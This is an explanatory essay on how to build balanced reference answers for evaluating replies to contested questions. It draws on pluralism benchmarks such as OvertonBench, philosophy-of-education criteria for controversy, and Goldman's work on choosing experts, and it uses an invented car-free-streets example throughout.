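# Constructing a balanced reference answer for contested questions

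## What a reference answer is, and what balanced can mean

A reference answer consists of an answer to a question and a list of its claims, positions, weights and sources. A checker compares other answers against it. Examiners who mark papers from a model solution and researchers who score language models do something similar, mostly with questions that have a known right answer. A question is contested when informed people still disagree about it after seeing the same evidence. The builder of a reference answer to a contested question must decide which positions to include, how much weight each deserves and how to word them. The builder may be a person, a panel, an institution or a model.

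What counts as balanced has become a practical question because people now ask AI systems about politics. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors in July 2025, and that AI companies responded by tuning their models against their own neutrality tests. The companies disclose little about how those tests work. Almost everyone involved wants balanced answers, but "balanced" has at least five meanings, and an answer can be balanced in one sense but not in another.

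### How a reply made of true statements misleads

Here is an invented case. A city has closed a few streets to cars on trial, and a resident asks an assistant whether the city should expand its car-free streets. The assistant replies that traffic injuries on the trial streets fell, that the air there became cleaner, that more people walked and cycled, that most shop owners in a survey reported more customers, and that most visitors enjoyed the place. All five statements are true. The assistant leaves out that deliveries took longer and that disabled residents complained about losing access by car. (The question comes from Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on how models might represent human disagreement. The trial and the reply are made up.)

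Suppose a person or an automatic checker now checks the reply. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) describes the usual method in detail. The checker splits the text into claims, which are single statements that can be verified separately, and looks each one up. The reply's precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims made. The assistant scores five out of five. If it had added the two unwelcome facts, it would have scored seven out of seven. Both replies have perfect precision because the checker only looks up claims that appear in the reply.

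Recall, the share of the relevant facts that a reply includes, would separate them, but measuring it requires a list of those facts. When Jafari and colleagues built such lists from retrieved documents, six language models, all now old, mostly scored lower on recall than on precision. On a mixed set of general prompts, GPT-4o-mini reached 33.4% precision and 7.2% recall. But the gap depends on the kind of question. On another of their three sets, half the models scored higher on recall.

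Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested claim-by-claim checking on texts that mislead although every statement in them is true. FactScore, a well-known checker of this type, scored 50.45 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect checker scores 100. The texts misled through the order of events rather than through omission, so the result shows a weakness of checking claims one at a time but gives little evidence of how common omissions are.

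In *RCMN*, Yi (2026) defines a message as misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages departs from the one that the evidence and context warrant, even if its statements are true. This definition fits the streets reply well. Yi's example is a social media post that accurately reports changes in a US poverty measure under Presidents Trump and Biden. The post encourages readers to credit one president and blame the other, and it gives too little room to the pandemic, the temporary relief programmes and the choice of measure. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives a smaller example. A conservative German newspaper reported that only half the respondents in a poll found the public broadcaster ARD balanced and that 22% found it left-leaning, but it omitted the 19% who found it conservative.

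The ARD case is easy to remedy because anyone can open the poll. Other researchers also had an existing text to compare against. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared news previews (a headline and a picture) with the full articles, and marked a preview as misleading when it gave readers a substantially different idea of the event than the article did. Annotators for *AuditFraudBench* (2026), a benchmark on corporate fraud, compared companies' statements to investors with evidence from later enforcement cases. A company might credit its growth to customer demand and omit that it had booked revenue too early.

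A model can have the comparison text and still miss misleading previews. In tests by Li and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B caught only 42% of them, and a version with 235 billion parameters caught 76%. But without the article, neither model would have had anything to compare the preview with. Nobody has written such an article for the car-free streets, so the builder has to write it.

### The reference as a record

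It helps to keep the record of what a good answer could draw on separate from the text that the builder writes from it. The language-model benchmark GAMUT, described in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026), is a working example. For each of its 1,813 questions, the record lists the facts that a complete answer should contain, with sources and one of three levels of importance. Fixed rules then turn the record into a checklist of pass-or-fail items, which a model can grade more consistently than a whole essay. The best of the 14 models tested scored 58.7%.

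GAMUT's questions are about topics such as the ingredients of jollof rice, so its records have no entry for disagreement. A record for a contested question also needs positions, the distinct answers that some people hold and defend. Chen and colleagues distinguish lists on which every item is required from lists on which any sufficient number will do. For example, a list of seven dishes that use an ingredient can be of the second kind, and naming two may be enough. Every position should be required, because if any two of three were enough, a reply could pass by naming two versions of "expand" without mentioning the people who object.

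Under their scoring, a missing fact earns nothing, while a contradicted fact loses two points and counts as two items in the total. In the streets example, with seven equally important facts on the checklist, the assistant's reply earns 5/7, or about 0.71, for stating the five favourable facts and omitting both drawbacks. A reply that stated the same five facts but denied the delivery delays and didn't mention access would earn 3/8. It seems right to penalise a falsehood more than an omission. Still, 0.71 looks generous for a reply that left out every drawback, and a builder who cares about one-sidedness should give the drawbacks more importance or score the positions separately.

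A simplified record for the streets might look like this. The three positions and the hypothetical percentages come from Wu and Bodhwani, and the rest is invented.

| Position | Share of residents | Factual claim it leans on most | Evidence for that claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | 50% | Shops gain customers | One survey of shop owners |
| Expand with exemptions | 30% | Exempting vans and disabled drivers keeps most of the safety gain | Injury counts before and after closure in two other cities |
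| Keep current access | 20% | Closures lengthen deliveries and reduce disabled residents' trips | A year of measurements on closed streets and similar open ones |

The full record would also contain the claims that aren't specific to any one position, a source for each claim, and a date. The date matters because evidence and opinion change. If couriers adapt in the second year of the trial, a later reply that there is no delay may be right, but a checker using an undated reference would mark it wrong.

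Some weights give the share of residents who hold a position, others rate the evidence from studies, and GAMUT's levels rate how much a fact matters to the answer. A record can hold all of these side by side, but a text cannot, because its length is limited and it has to present one position first. Keeping the record separate from the text lets a builder change the weighting without collecting everything again, and lets a critic see which part of the work to dispute.

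The builder's choice of sources limits what the reference answer can cover. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can in practice specify exactly which facts an answer should contain, so they measure completeness against a chosen set of texts and assume that those texts contain all the key information. If the builder in the city had read only the transport department's press releases, the complaints about access would be missing from the record, and the assistant's one-sided reply would score full marks on recall as well as precision.

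A list of common omissions gives the builder some protection against leaving things out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts the omissions that a model found in news stories into eight types, including missing consequences, comparisons and stakeholders. An answer that omits longer deliveries is missing a consequence, and one that omits the complaints about access is missing a stakeholder. The types came from a model's own summaries of its findings, so they work better as a checklist for the builder than as a proven classification.

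### Five meanings of balanced

With the record in hand, the builder can write at least five different texts and call each of them balanced.

One option is a consensus summary, which states what a group of experts can all accept. Transport planners, traders, couriers and disability advocates might all sign a statement that injuries fell on the trial streets, deliveries slowed and some disabled residents lost access. They would not all agree on whether to expand the trial, so the summary leaves that out, even though it is what the resident asked.

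"Balanced" can mean covering every reasonable answer to a question. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call a reply that does this Overton-pluralistic. They use "Overton window" for the set of reasonable answers, adapting the term from political science, where it means the policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. In the streets example, the reply would give all three positions and the main reason for each, but it need not say how many people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues note the risk of false balance, which is presenting positions as equally supported when they are not, and suggest that a reply could state the support or certainty behind each position.

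A third builder might divide the space in proportion to support. A 200-word reply would then give 100 words to broad expansion, 60 to expansion with exemptions and 40 to keeping current access. The related idea in the research literature, distributional pluralism, concerns how often a model gives each answer when many people ask, and a builder who writes a single text has to convert those frequencies into space. (Wikipedia's due weight rule also allots space by proportion, but counts prominence in reliable sources instead of people.)

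Proportion makes sense only once the builder names a reference population, the people or sources whose disagreement the reference should reflect. Wu and Bodhwani show that choosing a whole population can hide errors about the groups within it. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favour an option, a model that swaps the two groups' opinions still reproduces the overall 50–50 split. A reply about the streets could likewise match the whole city's opinion while reversing the views of disabled residents.

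Weighting by quality of evidence changes the order. The reply would open with the delays and the lost trips, because they are the best measured, and would add that the evidence for the gain in trade comes from a survey of shop owners. An evidence grade, which rates how much confidence a body of studies warrants, can justify that order. But the grade applies only to factual claims, and a position also includes value judgments that no study can settle, such as how many minutes of a courier's day one avoided injury is worth.

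The last meaning of "balanced" depends on how readers judge the answer. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes maximum equal approval, which means that opposing sides approve of the same answer equally and as much as possible. The builder would show several drafts to residents for and against expansion and keep the one that both groups approve of most and about equally. That draft might well have a short paragraph for each side and a closing line on the trade-off.

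### Where the meanings conflict

"Keep current access" has the fewest supporters in the table but the best evidence. A builder who allots space by number of supporters puts it last, with 40 words, while one who goes by evidence puts it first. No wording satisfies both, and more information will not help, because they already agree on every entry in the record.

Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer does not resolve this conflict. An answer qualifies if suggestive though inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population agree with it. This helps the builder decide which positions to include, since it admits both a well-evidenced minority position and a popular one with thin evidence, but it doesn't help rank them. Suppose 60% of residents believed that closures push injuries onto neighbouring streets, and careful counts showed no such effect. A reply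 that allotted space by popularity would spend most of its length on the belief, while one that weighted positions by evidence would state the belief in a sentence and then give the counts.

Coverage and equal approval can conflict too. Stray and colleagues point out that adding positions to a reply can only improve its coverage score, but including one group's position may lower another group's approval, and the added length makes the reply harder to read. If a few residents want cars banned from the whole city centre, including their view makes the reply more complete but may well annoy the traders.

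The builder can solve part of the problem by dividing the question. Whether deliveries took longer is a factual matter that evidence should decide, however many people think otherwise. How much delay a city should accept for quieter streets is a matter of values, for which it is much better to count how many people hold each view or seek approval from both sides. Stray and colleagues limit their definition in this way. They would test answers on whether people favour carbon taxes, but not on whether climate change is occurring. Questions rarely divide cleanly, however. "Reasonable access for disabled residents" is partly a measurement and partly a judgement about what a city owes people. The builder should therefore record, before drafting, which meaning of balance applies to each part of the question. Otherwise two checkers could defensibly disagree about whether the same reply is balanced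 or one-sided.

The builder of a reference answer first finds out which parts of the question are contested and who disagrees, then lists the positions and checks that none is missing. The builder then gathers the evidence behind each position and summarizes what the experts agree on. After that, the builder decides how much space to give each position, writes the text, and tests it with people on each side. A second builder can repeat the work independently to show how much of the result came from the first builder's choices.

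## Deciding which parts of the question are contested, and among whom

Whether the city should expand its car-free streets is contested, but parts of the question have answers that nobody disputes, such as the number of injuries on the trial streets, which the city can count. So the builder first splits the question into parts and decides, for each part, whether the reference will state an answer or describe a disagreement. The builder then chooses the reference population, because residents may disagree about something on which traffic engineers agree, or the other way round.

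### Splitting the question

A useful first step is to check what the question asks for. *Not All Queries Are Created Equal*, by the model-evaluation company Forum AI, compares two requests about student loans. A request to summarise the Republican argument against loan forgiveness calls for a faithful account of that side, and a rebuttal would make the answer worse. A question about whether to expand loan forgiveness calls for the whole debate. For borderline cases, the company asks whether ignoring the more disputed element would leave the question unanswered. Someone who asks what illegal immigration costs Texas border towns wants an economic analysis, so the answer can leave out the debate over border walls.

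The streets question does need the whole debate. It has factual parts (including predictions), value parts, and conceptual parts, which are about what the words mean. One conceptual part is whether a street is still car-free if delivery vans may use it until ten in the morning.

People rarely state these separately. A resident might say that the closures are an attack on disabled people. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) reviews the terms that language researchers use for such statements, and these terms help to separate the parts of the resident's sentence. The resident takes a stance against a target (the closures), appeals to a value (equal access) and implies the checkable claim that disabled residents now make fewer trips. Daffara and colleagues also note that an opinion need not express any feeling, as in "Bin Laden is hiding in Pakistan", which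 was an opinion about a matter of fact. A builder who classified everything called an opinion as a value would therefore misclassify some factual claims.

Some apparent disagreements disappear at this stage. One report might find that injuries fell by a third and another that they barely changed, and both can be right if one counts the trial streets and the other the whole city. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which a model has to find all the valid answers to a question and identify any pairs that conflict. The eight models tested did this poorly. A builder can check for conflicts by hand by asking whether both answers in each pair could be true.

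The builder needs to test whether each part of the question is contested separately from whether it is a matter of fact or value. For example, people often dispute the number of civilians killed in a recent war, even though it is a fact, and a reference can simply state the value judgement that slavery is wrong.

### When a part counts as contested

Philosophers of education have argued about such a test for years, because teachers face much the same decision. A teacher can try to persuade pupils that a belief is correct, or explain several positions without steering pupils towards any of them. Michael Hand, whose 2007 and 2008 articles are at the centre of the debate, calls the first directive teaching and the second non-directive teaching. Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a guide to the 2007 article, sets out the three criteria Hand compares.

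On the behavioural criterion, a matter is controversial if people disagree about it. A builder could apply this using only an opinion poll. Hand rejects the criterion because some people deny that the earth is round, and nobody thinks that teachers should therefore treat the earth's shape as an open question.

The behavioural criterion can also fail in the opposite direction, because people can stop arguing about a question without having resolved it. Petrovic (2016) describes work by Hartsell and Harden on ability grouping and the resegregation of schools, two policies that now seem to cause little controversy. Hartsell and Harden regard that as a step backwards.

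The political criterion counts a moral question as controversial if the state's public values, meaning its commitment to basic rights and liberties, neither commend nor condemn the conduct. Hand points out that philosophers disagree about which values the state commends. His main objection is that the line between public and private matters limits what a state may force people to do, whereas teachers only recommend. For example, schools rightly teach that a healthy diet is good, even though no government should dictate what people eat. The criterion poses another problem for a reference answer that people in several countries will read, because public values differ between countries.

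Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy defend the related idea that teachers should treat an issue as open if it is the subject of live political debate. Jordan (2021) recounts one of their cases, in which Joel Kushner asked his students whether US military intelligence should use torture in interrogations, a question that then divided the Bush administration and its critics. He later realised that the materials he had chosen steered the students towards rejecting torture. Hess and McAvoy conclude that he was wrong to steer them after presenting the question as open. A builder makes the same mistake by marking a part as open and then collecting sources that nearly all support one position.

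Live political debate seems a poor test of whether a factual part of the question is contested, because a party could then reopen any established finding by denying it often enough. But if politicians are arguing about a finding, readers have probably heard it denied, so the reference should explain why it states only one answer.

Hand prefers the epistemic criterion, under which a matter is controversial only if more than one position on it is rationally defensible. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, restates this as a rule that teachers should teach what is known to be true as true and correct what is known to be false. If nobody knows whether a claim is true but it has enough in its favour to be taken seriously, they should present it as possible and let pupils judge. The same rule applies to science, politics, morals and religion.

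Hand applied the epistemic criterion to the question of whether homosexual acts are morally wrong. He examined three arguments that they are, found none rationally defensible, and concluded that schools should teach that such acts are acceptable. The number of people who disagree makes no difference under this criterion. But Aldridge notes that a critic could accept the criterion and still reject Hand's conclusion by finding a defensible argument that such acts are wrong. A builder who adopts the criterion therefore still has to decide whose judgement of the arguments counts.

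Tillson thinks Hand's two main arguments for the criterion fail, and defends it only for "momentous" propositions, where being wrong has serious consequences. He also discusses critics who would change the terms of the debate. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith find the choice between directive and non-directive teaching too restrictive, while Maughn Gregory wants teachers to concentrate on how people form and test beliefs. Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, argues that the debate about criteria rests on false assumptions. Hand (2025), in *Revisited*, surveys the objections and still defends his view.

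Warnick and Smith's complaint has less force for a reference answer, because a written text can express any degree of confidence. But a checker still has to mark a reply as right or wrong. Tillson similarly observes that a teacher can mark "2 + 2 = 5" as wrong in an exam, but not "blue is nicer than pink". So a builder could ask, for each part of the question, whether a checker should penalise a reply that contradicts the reference. If not, the part is open, and the reference should describe the disagreement.

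The epistemic criterion suits a builder best of the three, but few builders can assess every argument themselves. They can instead take persistent disagreement among informed people as evidence that more than one position is defensible. This is less demanding than Hand's own procedure, and it can give the wrong result when informed people share a mistake.

### Treating settled matters as open, and open ones as settled

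Forum AI ran into the first of these errors when it built a classifier, a program that sorts questions before other programs grade the replies. The classifier kept labelling the question of which countries recognised Palestine in 2024 as a debate. The grading programs would then have penalised a model for giving a plain list instead of presenting both sides. The topic is politically sensitive, but governments announce recognition publicly, so people who welcomed those decisions and people who condemned them can agree on the list. They disagree about whether the governments were right.

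Builders can make the opposite error with casualty figures. The number of civilians killed in a recent conflict is often disputed, but a builder might enter a single figure because the question seems to need only a lookup. Forum AI treats a one-line answer to such a question as incomplete. The reference should give the main figures, who produced each one and whom each source counts as a civilian. If it gives only one figure, a checker will mark down replies that give another defensible one. Under the scoring that Chen and colleagues use, such a reply would do worse than one that gave no figure.

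Treating a part of the question as open whenever there is doubt can exaggerate how much is contested. Forum AI reports that it began with a rule of that kind and found that its classifier then labelled far too many questions as debates. The classifier even treated a request to summarise the National Rifle Association's argument against an assault weapons ban as a request for both sides. By the company's own account, after dozens of revisions the classifier agreed with expert graders on 96% of a sample of over 500 questions. The company gives no separate figure for the hard cases, which are the ones that matter to a builder.

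Here is how a builder might sort some parts of the streets question.

| Part | Kind | What the reference does | Whose judgement counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did injuries fall on the trial streets? | Factual | States the counts | People who know the injury data |
| Would closing other streets have the same effect? | Factual | Describes a disagreement | Road-safety researchers |
| Is a street car-free if vans may enter until ten? | Conceptual | States the city's definition and mentions the stricter one | Planners and traders |
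| Does access for disabled residents matter at all? | Value | States that it does | Residents, who all accept this |
| How much delay is a quieter street worth? | Value | Describes a disagreement | Residents, with disabled residents also counted separately |

### Whose disagreement to reflect

The last column of the table names a reference population for each part. Wu and Bodhwani treat choosing this population as separate from deciding what a system should do with disagreement. Besides covering positions or matching how common they are, a system might follow a condition that the user sets, which they call steerable pluralism. In the streets example, a user might ask for an answer that prioritizes access for people with limited mobility. Whichever aim the system has, some group's judgements must define success, and that group may be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup.

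Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works, but only 29 specified both choices clearly enough to classify. The eligible works on covering positions all used a whole population. Wu and Bodhwani found none that tested whether answers cover the positions within a particular subgroup, so a builder who wants to do this for disabled residents has little earlier work to follow.

Their example of two equal groups, with 80% and 20% in favour of an option, shows why the choice matters. Overall support is each group's share of the population multiplied by its support, added up:

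0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

A model that reverses the groups predicts 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, which is also 0.5. Wu and Bodhwani measure the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted shares, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The model matches the whole population exactly, with a distance of 0, but is far off within each group, where the distance is half of 0.6 + 0.6, or 0.6.

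The match is perfect only because the groups are equally large. If the first group made up 70% of the population, true support would be 62% and predicted support 38%, a distance of 0.24. The builder would notice an error but would still underestimate its size within the groups by more than half. Errors about small groups are easier to miss. Suppose disabled residents are a tenth of the city, and a reference reports 80% support among them when the true figure is 20%. If the rest of the reference is correct, the citywide figure is off by only six points.

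Checking every subgroup doesn't fully solve the problem, because smaller groups have fewer respondents. In a random survey of 1,000 residents, the margin of error for an evenly split question is about three percentage points. For 100 disabled respondents it is about ten points, and for 20 disabled respondents over 65 it is about 22. The builder also can't use the formula above to combine groups that overlap, such as disabled residents and shop owners.

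For factual parts, the general population is usually the wrong reference. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog summarises a classification by Robertson that depends on who disagrees. Some controversies divide experts and the public alike, some set experts against a large part of the public, and others occur only among experts. If experts agree and many residents don't, the reference should state the experts' answer and report, as a separate fact, that many residents reject it. If only the experts disagree, the reference should describe their disagreement even though most residents have never heard of it. (A builder can also use reliable publications as the reference population, as Wikipedia does.)

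### Deciding which experts to include

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert more than another. The same kinds of evidence bear on who belongs in a population of experts, which someone building a reference answer has to decide even when they don't have to choose between those experts.

Goldman separates a field's primary questions, such as whether closures reduce injuries, from its secondary questions, such as what studies exist and what leading researchers make of them. In his strict sense, an expert knows many truths of both kinds, so a researcher who is largely wrong about the primary questions is not an expert, however well read. He also allows a weaker sense that requires only knowledge of the secondary questions. The weaker sense is better for describing a disagreement, because a builder who counted only researchers with the right answer as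 experts would need to know the answer already.

He then considers five sources of evidence. One is how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and gets no reply, a novice has some reason to trust that expert, even without understanding the details. But a well-coached speaker can give the same impression.

Credentials and the opinions of other experts are a second source. They show that established members of a field approve of someone's training, which helps less when the field itself is in doubt.

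Evidence of interests and biases is often easier for an outsider to find. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A builder should record who paid for each study. But a bias shared by a whole field is hard to see from outside. For instance, researchers who compete for funding may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when every available expert may be biased, and suggests that this is often our situation. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

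Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only a specialist can work out today when an eclipse will occur in 2130, but on the day anyone in the right place can see whether the specialist was right. In the streets example, the builder could compare transport researchers' predictions from before earlier closures with what happened. Such records are often unavailable, and they can't help with value questions, because no later event shows how much a quiet street is worth.

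The remaining source is agreement, and Goldman's argument about it is mathematical. Suppose an expert accepts a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. Her acceptance is twice as likely if the claim is true, so someone who started at even odds should now give it a probability of two thirds. If a second, equally reliable expert independently accepts the claim, the odds double again and the probability rises to four fifths. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, his agreement adds nothing, and neither would the agreement of fifty more followers.

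The second expert doesn't have to be a perfect copy for this to happen. His agreement counts as further evidence only if

If she accepts the claim, he is more likely to accept it when it is true than when it is false.

If he follows her 40% of the time whether she is right or wrong, the two probabilities are equal and the builder learns nothing from his agreement. Goldman would therefore not side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions. In the streets example, ten researchers who all rely on one before-and-after study should count as little more than one researcher. The same caution applies to polls of economists about minimum wages.

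Goldman calls his conclusion mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and proposes giving up the search for a solution. Someone building a reference answer still has to choose which groups of experts to include, but can record the reason for including each one so that a critic can try another group.

### Philosophers on the existence of God

The choice of experts can reverse the reported balance. The 2009 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers whether they accepted or leaned towards theism or atheism. Feser (2009) reports the results for the survey's target faculty and for two groups of specialists.

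| Group | Atheism | Theism | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All target faculty | 72.8% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Philosophy of religion | 19.1% | 72.3% | 8.5% |
| Medieval and Renaissance philosophy | 41.1% | 29.4% | 29.4% |

A builder who allotted 200 words in proportion to these figures would give theism 29 words if the reference population were all faculty and 145 if it were philosophers of religion. The question is open in both groups, since each contains a sizeable minority.

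The gap may have persisted. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, from Reflections on What Matters, reports that 66.95% of respondents in the 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards atheism. A reader commenting there puts theism among specialists in philosophy of religion at 69.5%, but a builder should check that figure against the survey before using it.

Adriano Mannino, whom Skeptic Ink quotes, proposes two explanations for why philosophers of religion are more likely than other philosophers to believe in God. They may know the arguments best, and the arguments for God's existence may be stronger than other philosophers realise. If so, a builder should give the specialists more weight. Or the field may attract people who already believe in God, in which case the high share of believers reflects who chose the subject. exapologist (2012) reports that the main objection to deferring to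 these specialists combines self-selection with motivated reasoning and confirmation bias.

These explanations have different implications under Goldman's test. If most specialists believed in God before they studied the arguments, and would have kept believing regardless of the arguments' quality, their agreement is no evidence that the arguments are good. Their agreement is some evidence if many of them changed their minds because of what they read. The survey percentages don't show which is the case, so a builder would need to know what the specialists believed when they entered the field and how many changed their minds in each direction.

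The figures for medieval specialists don't settle the matter. These specialists presumably know the classic arguments for God's existence well, and more of them are atheists than theists, which counts somewhat against the expertise explanation. But the proportion of theists among them is twice that among faculty overall, which both explanations can account for. Self-selection may also affect the comparison group. Philosophers who find the arguments for God hopeless have little reason to specialise in them, so some informed atheists will be missing from the specialist figures.

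Until someone has that evidence, the builder should report both populations, label them and give both explanations for the gap. The labels need care, because Skeptic Ink attributes the 72.8% to all 3,226 philosophers who took the 2009 survey, while Feser attributes it to the target faculty alone. How many philosophers hold a view is a factual matter even when the view is contested, and mistakes about it have consequences. *What do philosophers believe? (2014)*, the published account of the 2009 survey, gives the example of a writer who leaves a distinction out of an article because she wrongly thinks that most philosophers reject it, which makes the article worse by her own standards.

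## Listing the positions and checking that none is missing

The record for the streets question included three positions (expand broadly, expand with exemptions, keep current access), but someone building a reference answer in practice would have to find the positions and judge whether the list is complete.

### Where the positions come from

The most direct method is to ask residents, the reference population, to answer the question in their own words, and then group the answers. A cheaper method is to read what people have already written, such as letters to the council or comments on a local forum.

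Debate websites offer ready-made lists of opinions. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a site where users sort points for and against a claim. Each topic had between 4 and 18 opinions, with an average of 7.6. But most of these are arguments for a position, such as the argument that a right to basic healthcare could lead to a shortage of doctors. Several arguments can support the same position, so a builder who copied the list might end up with many arguments but only two positions, for and against, neither of which would cover "expand with exemptions".

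A builder can also ask several language models for positions and pool the results. This is fast, but the models may list one position several times in different words. When Nie and colleagues asked models to count the distinct opinions in a paragraph, the models tended to overcount. Models may also neglect uncommon positions. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared readers' book reviews with language models' reviews of the same books. Some models came close to the readers' full range, but rarer perspectives were underrepresented.

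### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani give two formulas for comparing a reply with a list of positions. Let H be the set of positions that the reference population supports or finds defensible, and M the set of positions in the reply.

Coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

Validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

The vertical bars mean the number of positions in a set, and M ∩ H is the set of positions in both M and H. Coverage corresponds to recall and validity to precision, except that validity depends on whether people support a position, not on whether a statement is true.

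Suppose one reply to the streets question gives the cases for broad expansion and for current access. Its coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 2/2. Another reply gives all three positions and adds four that no resident holds, such as putting a roof over every street. Its coverage is higher, at 3/3, but its validity is only 3/7. Coverage does not penalise padding, so a developer who selected models by coverage alone would favour models that list as many positions as possible, including ones nobody holds.

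Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured a similar trade-off on creative tasks. In one task, five small models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the share of human answers that the models came close to from 21% to just under 50%. The share of the models' answers that resembled any human answer fell from 97% to 92%. This task wasn't political, but a builder who raises the temperature to get a longer list of positions should expect some of the additions to be positions that nobody holds.

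Both measures depend on the list being complete. Suppose some residents want the streets closed to cars only at weekends, but the builder listed only the other three positions. A reply that gives all four positions would score 3/4 on validity, while one that omits only weekend closures would score full marks on both measures. So the builder needs some way to judge the list.

### OvertonBench

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OvertonBench, a benchmark that derives its positions from people's votes. The people who hold each position then decide whether a reply represents it.

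The researchers recruited 1,208 English-speaking participants in the United States, chosen to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. They used 60 questions. Fifteen were political, on topics such as tariffs and the death penalty, and the other 45 were about values and everyday life, such as whether piracy is theft. Each participant answered three questions. For each one, the participant:

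- wrote a short answer in their own words;
- rated replies from eight language models, from 1 if the reply did not represent their perspective at all to 5 if it represented it fully;
- voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants. (The earliest participants voted on statements from a pilot study or from a language model, because there were no others yet.)

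An algorithm adapted from Polis, an online tool for finding groups of opinion, then grouped participants who had voted alike. The researchers chose the settings that separated the groups best on each question. Each group counts as one position. This method lets the participants' own votes determine which differences matter, so neither the builder nor a model has to decide whether two statements mean the same thing. The groups look reasonably distinct, since participants approved on average of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

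A reply covers a position if the people who hold it give the reply an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is its average coverage over all questions. Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, so a typical reply satisfied the holders of about two positions in five. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated a pooled score, counting a position as covered if any of the eight replies covered it. The pooled score was 0.687, so for almost a third of the positions, none of the eight replies satisfied the people who held them.

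This result is a reason for caution about building a list by pooling models' answers, but it probably overstates the problem. The models were answering a question, not listing every position. A position would also count as uncovered if a reply mentioned it in half a sentence and its holders gave that reply an average rating of 3, even though someone building a list could have copied the position from the reply.

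The gun control question shows how the scoring works. It asks whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, and the votes produced six positions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues consider a reply that covers two of them. About 61% of participants thought that gun laws should be stricter to reduce violence, and about 5% held a mixed position that accepts regulation but affirms gun rights. If every position counts equally, the reply's coverage is

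2/6 = 0.33

If each position counts in proportion to the number of people who hold it, the result is

0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66

The builder's choice between these depends on whether the reference should give positions equal or proportional space. The two scores match the results of OpenAI's o4-mini on this question, and the other seven models scored 0 on both measures. Seven replies about gun control are unlikely to have all left out stricter laws, so the zeros probably reflect how supporters of each position judged its treatment.

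Weighting by number of holders raised the average score to 0.48, but a reply that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.524. Only DeepSeek V3 did better, at 0.530. So the models often failed to satisfy even the people with the most common position. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may vary more in large groups. Averaging the ratings may also contribute. They define a position as covered if most of its holders feel represented, but they measure this by the average rating. If five holders gave ratings of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, the average would be 3.8 and the position would count as uncovered, although three of the five were fully satisfied.

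The choice of 4 as the threshold matters somewhat. The researchers tried four lower thresholds, down to 3.6, and the top three models stayed the same. Over all 60 questions, the typical correlation with the original unweighted ranking (Kendall's tau) was 0.64, equivalent to about 5 of the 28 pairs of models changing order.

A larger concern for a builder is that very few people may hold a given position. Each of the 1,208 participants answered three of the 60 questions, so each question had about 60 respondents, and the mixed position on gun control comes from about three of them. On universal basic income, three of the models each covered only one position, with a weight of 0.017, or one person in 60. The algorithm found between 3 and 19 positions on the political questions, and it could treat a single unusual voter as a position. Before adding such a position to a reference, a builder should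 look for other people who hold it.

A random sample of 60 people can also miss positions. If 1% of the population holds a position, the chance that nobody in the sample holds it is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55%. If 5% hold it, the chance is about 5%.

All eight models came out in late 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. To test three newer models without recruiting more people, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would rate the replies to the political questions. In their checks, rankings based on such predictions had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human rankings. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188, all below o4-mini's 0.362. These three models are no longer current either, and the predictions can be wrong by enough to change the order. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predicted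 score was 0.329, while the score from human ratings was 0.226.

### Coverage and perceived neutrality

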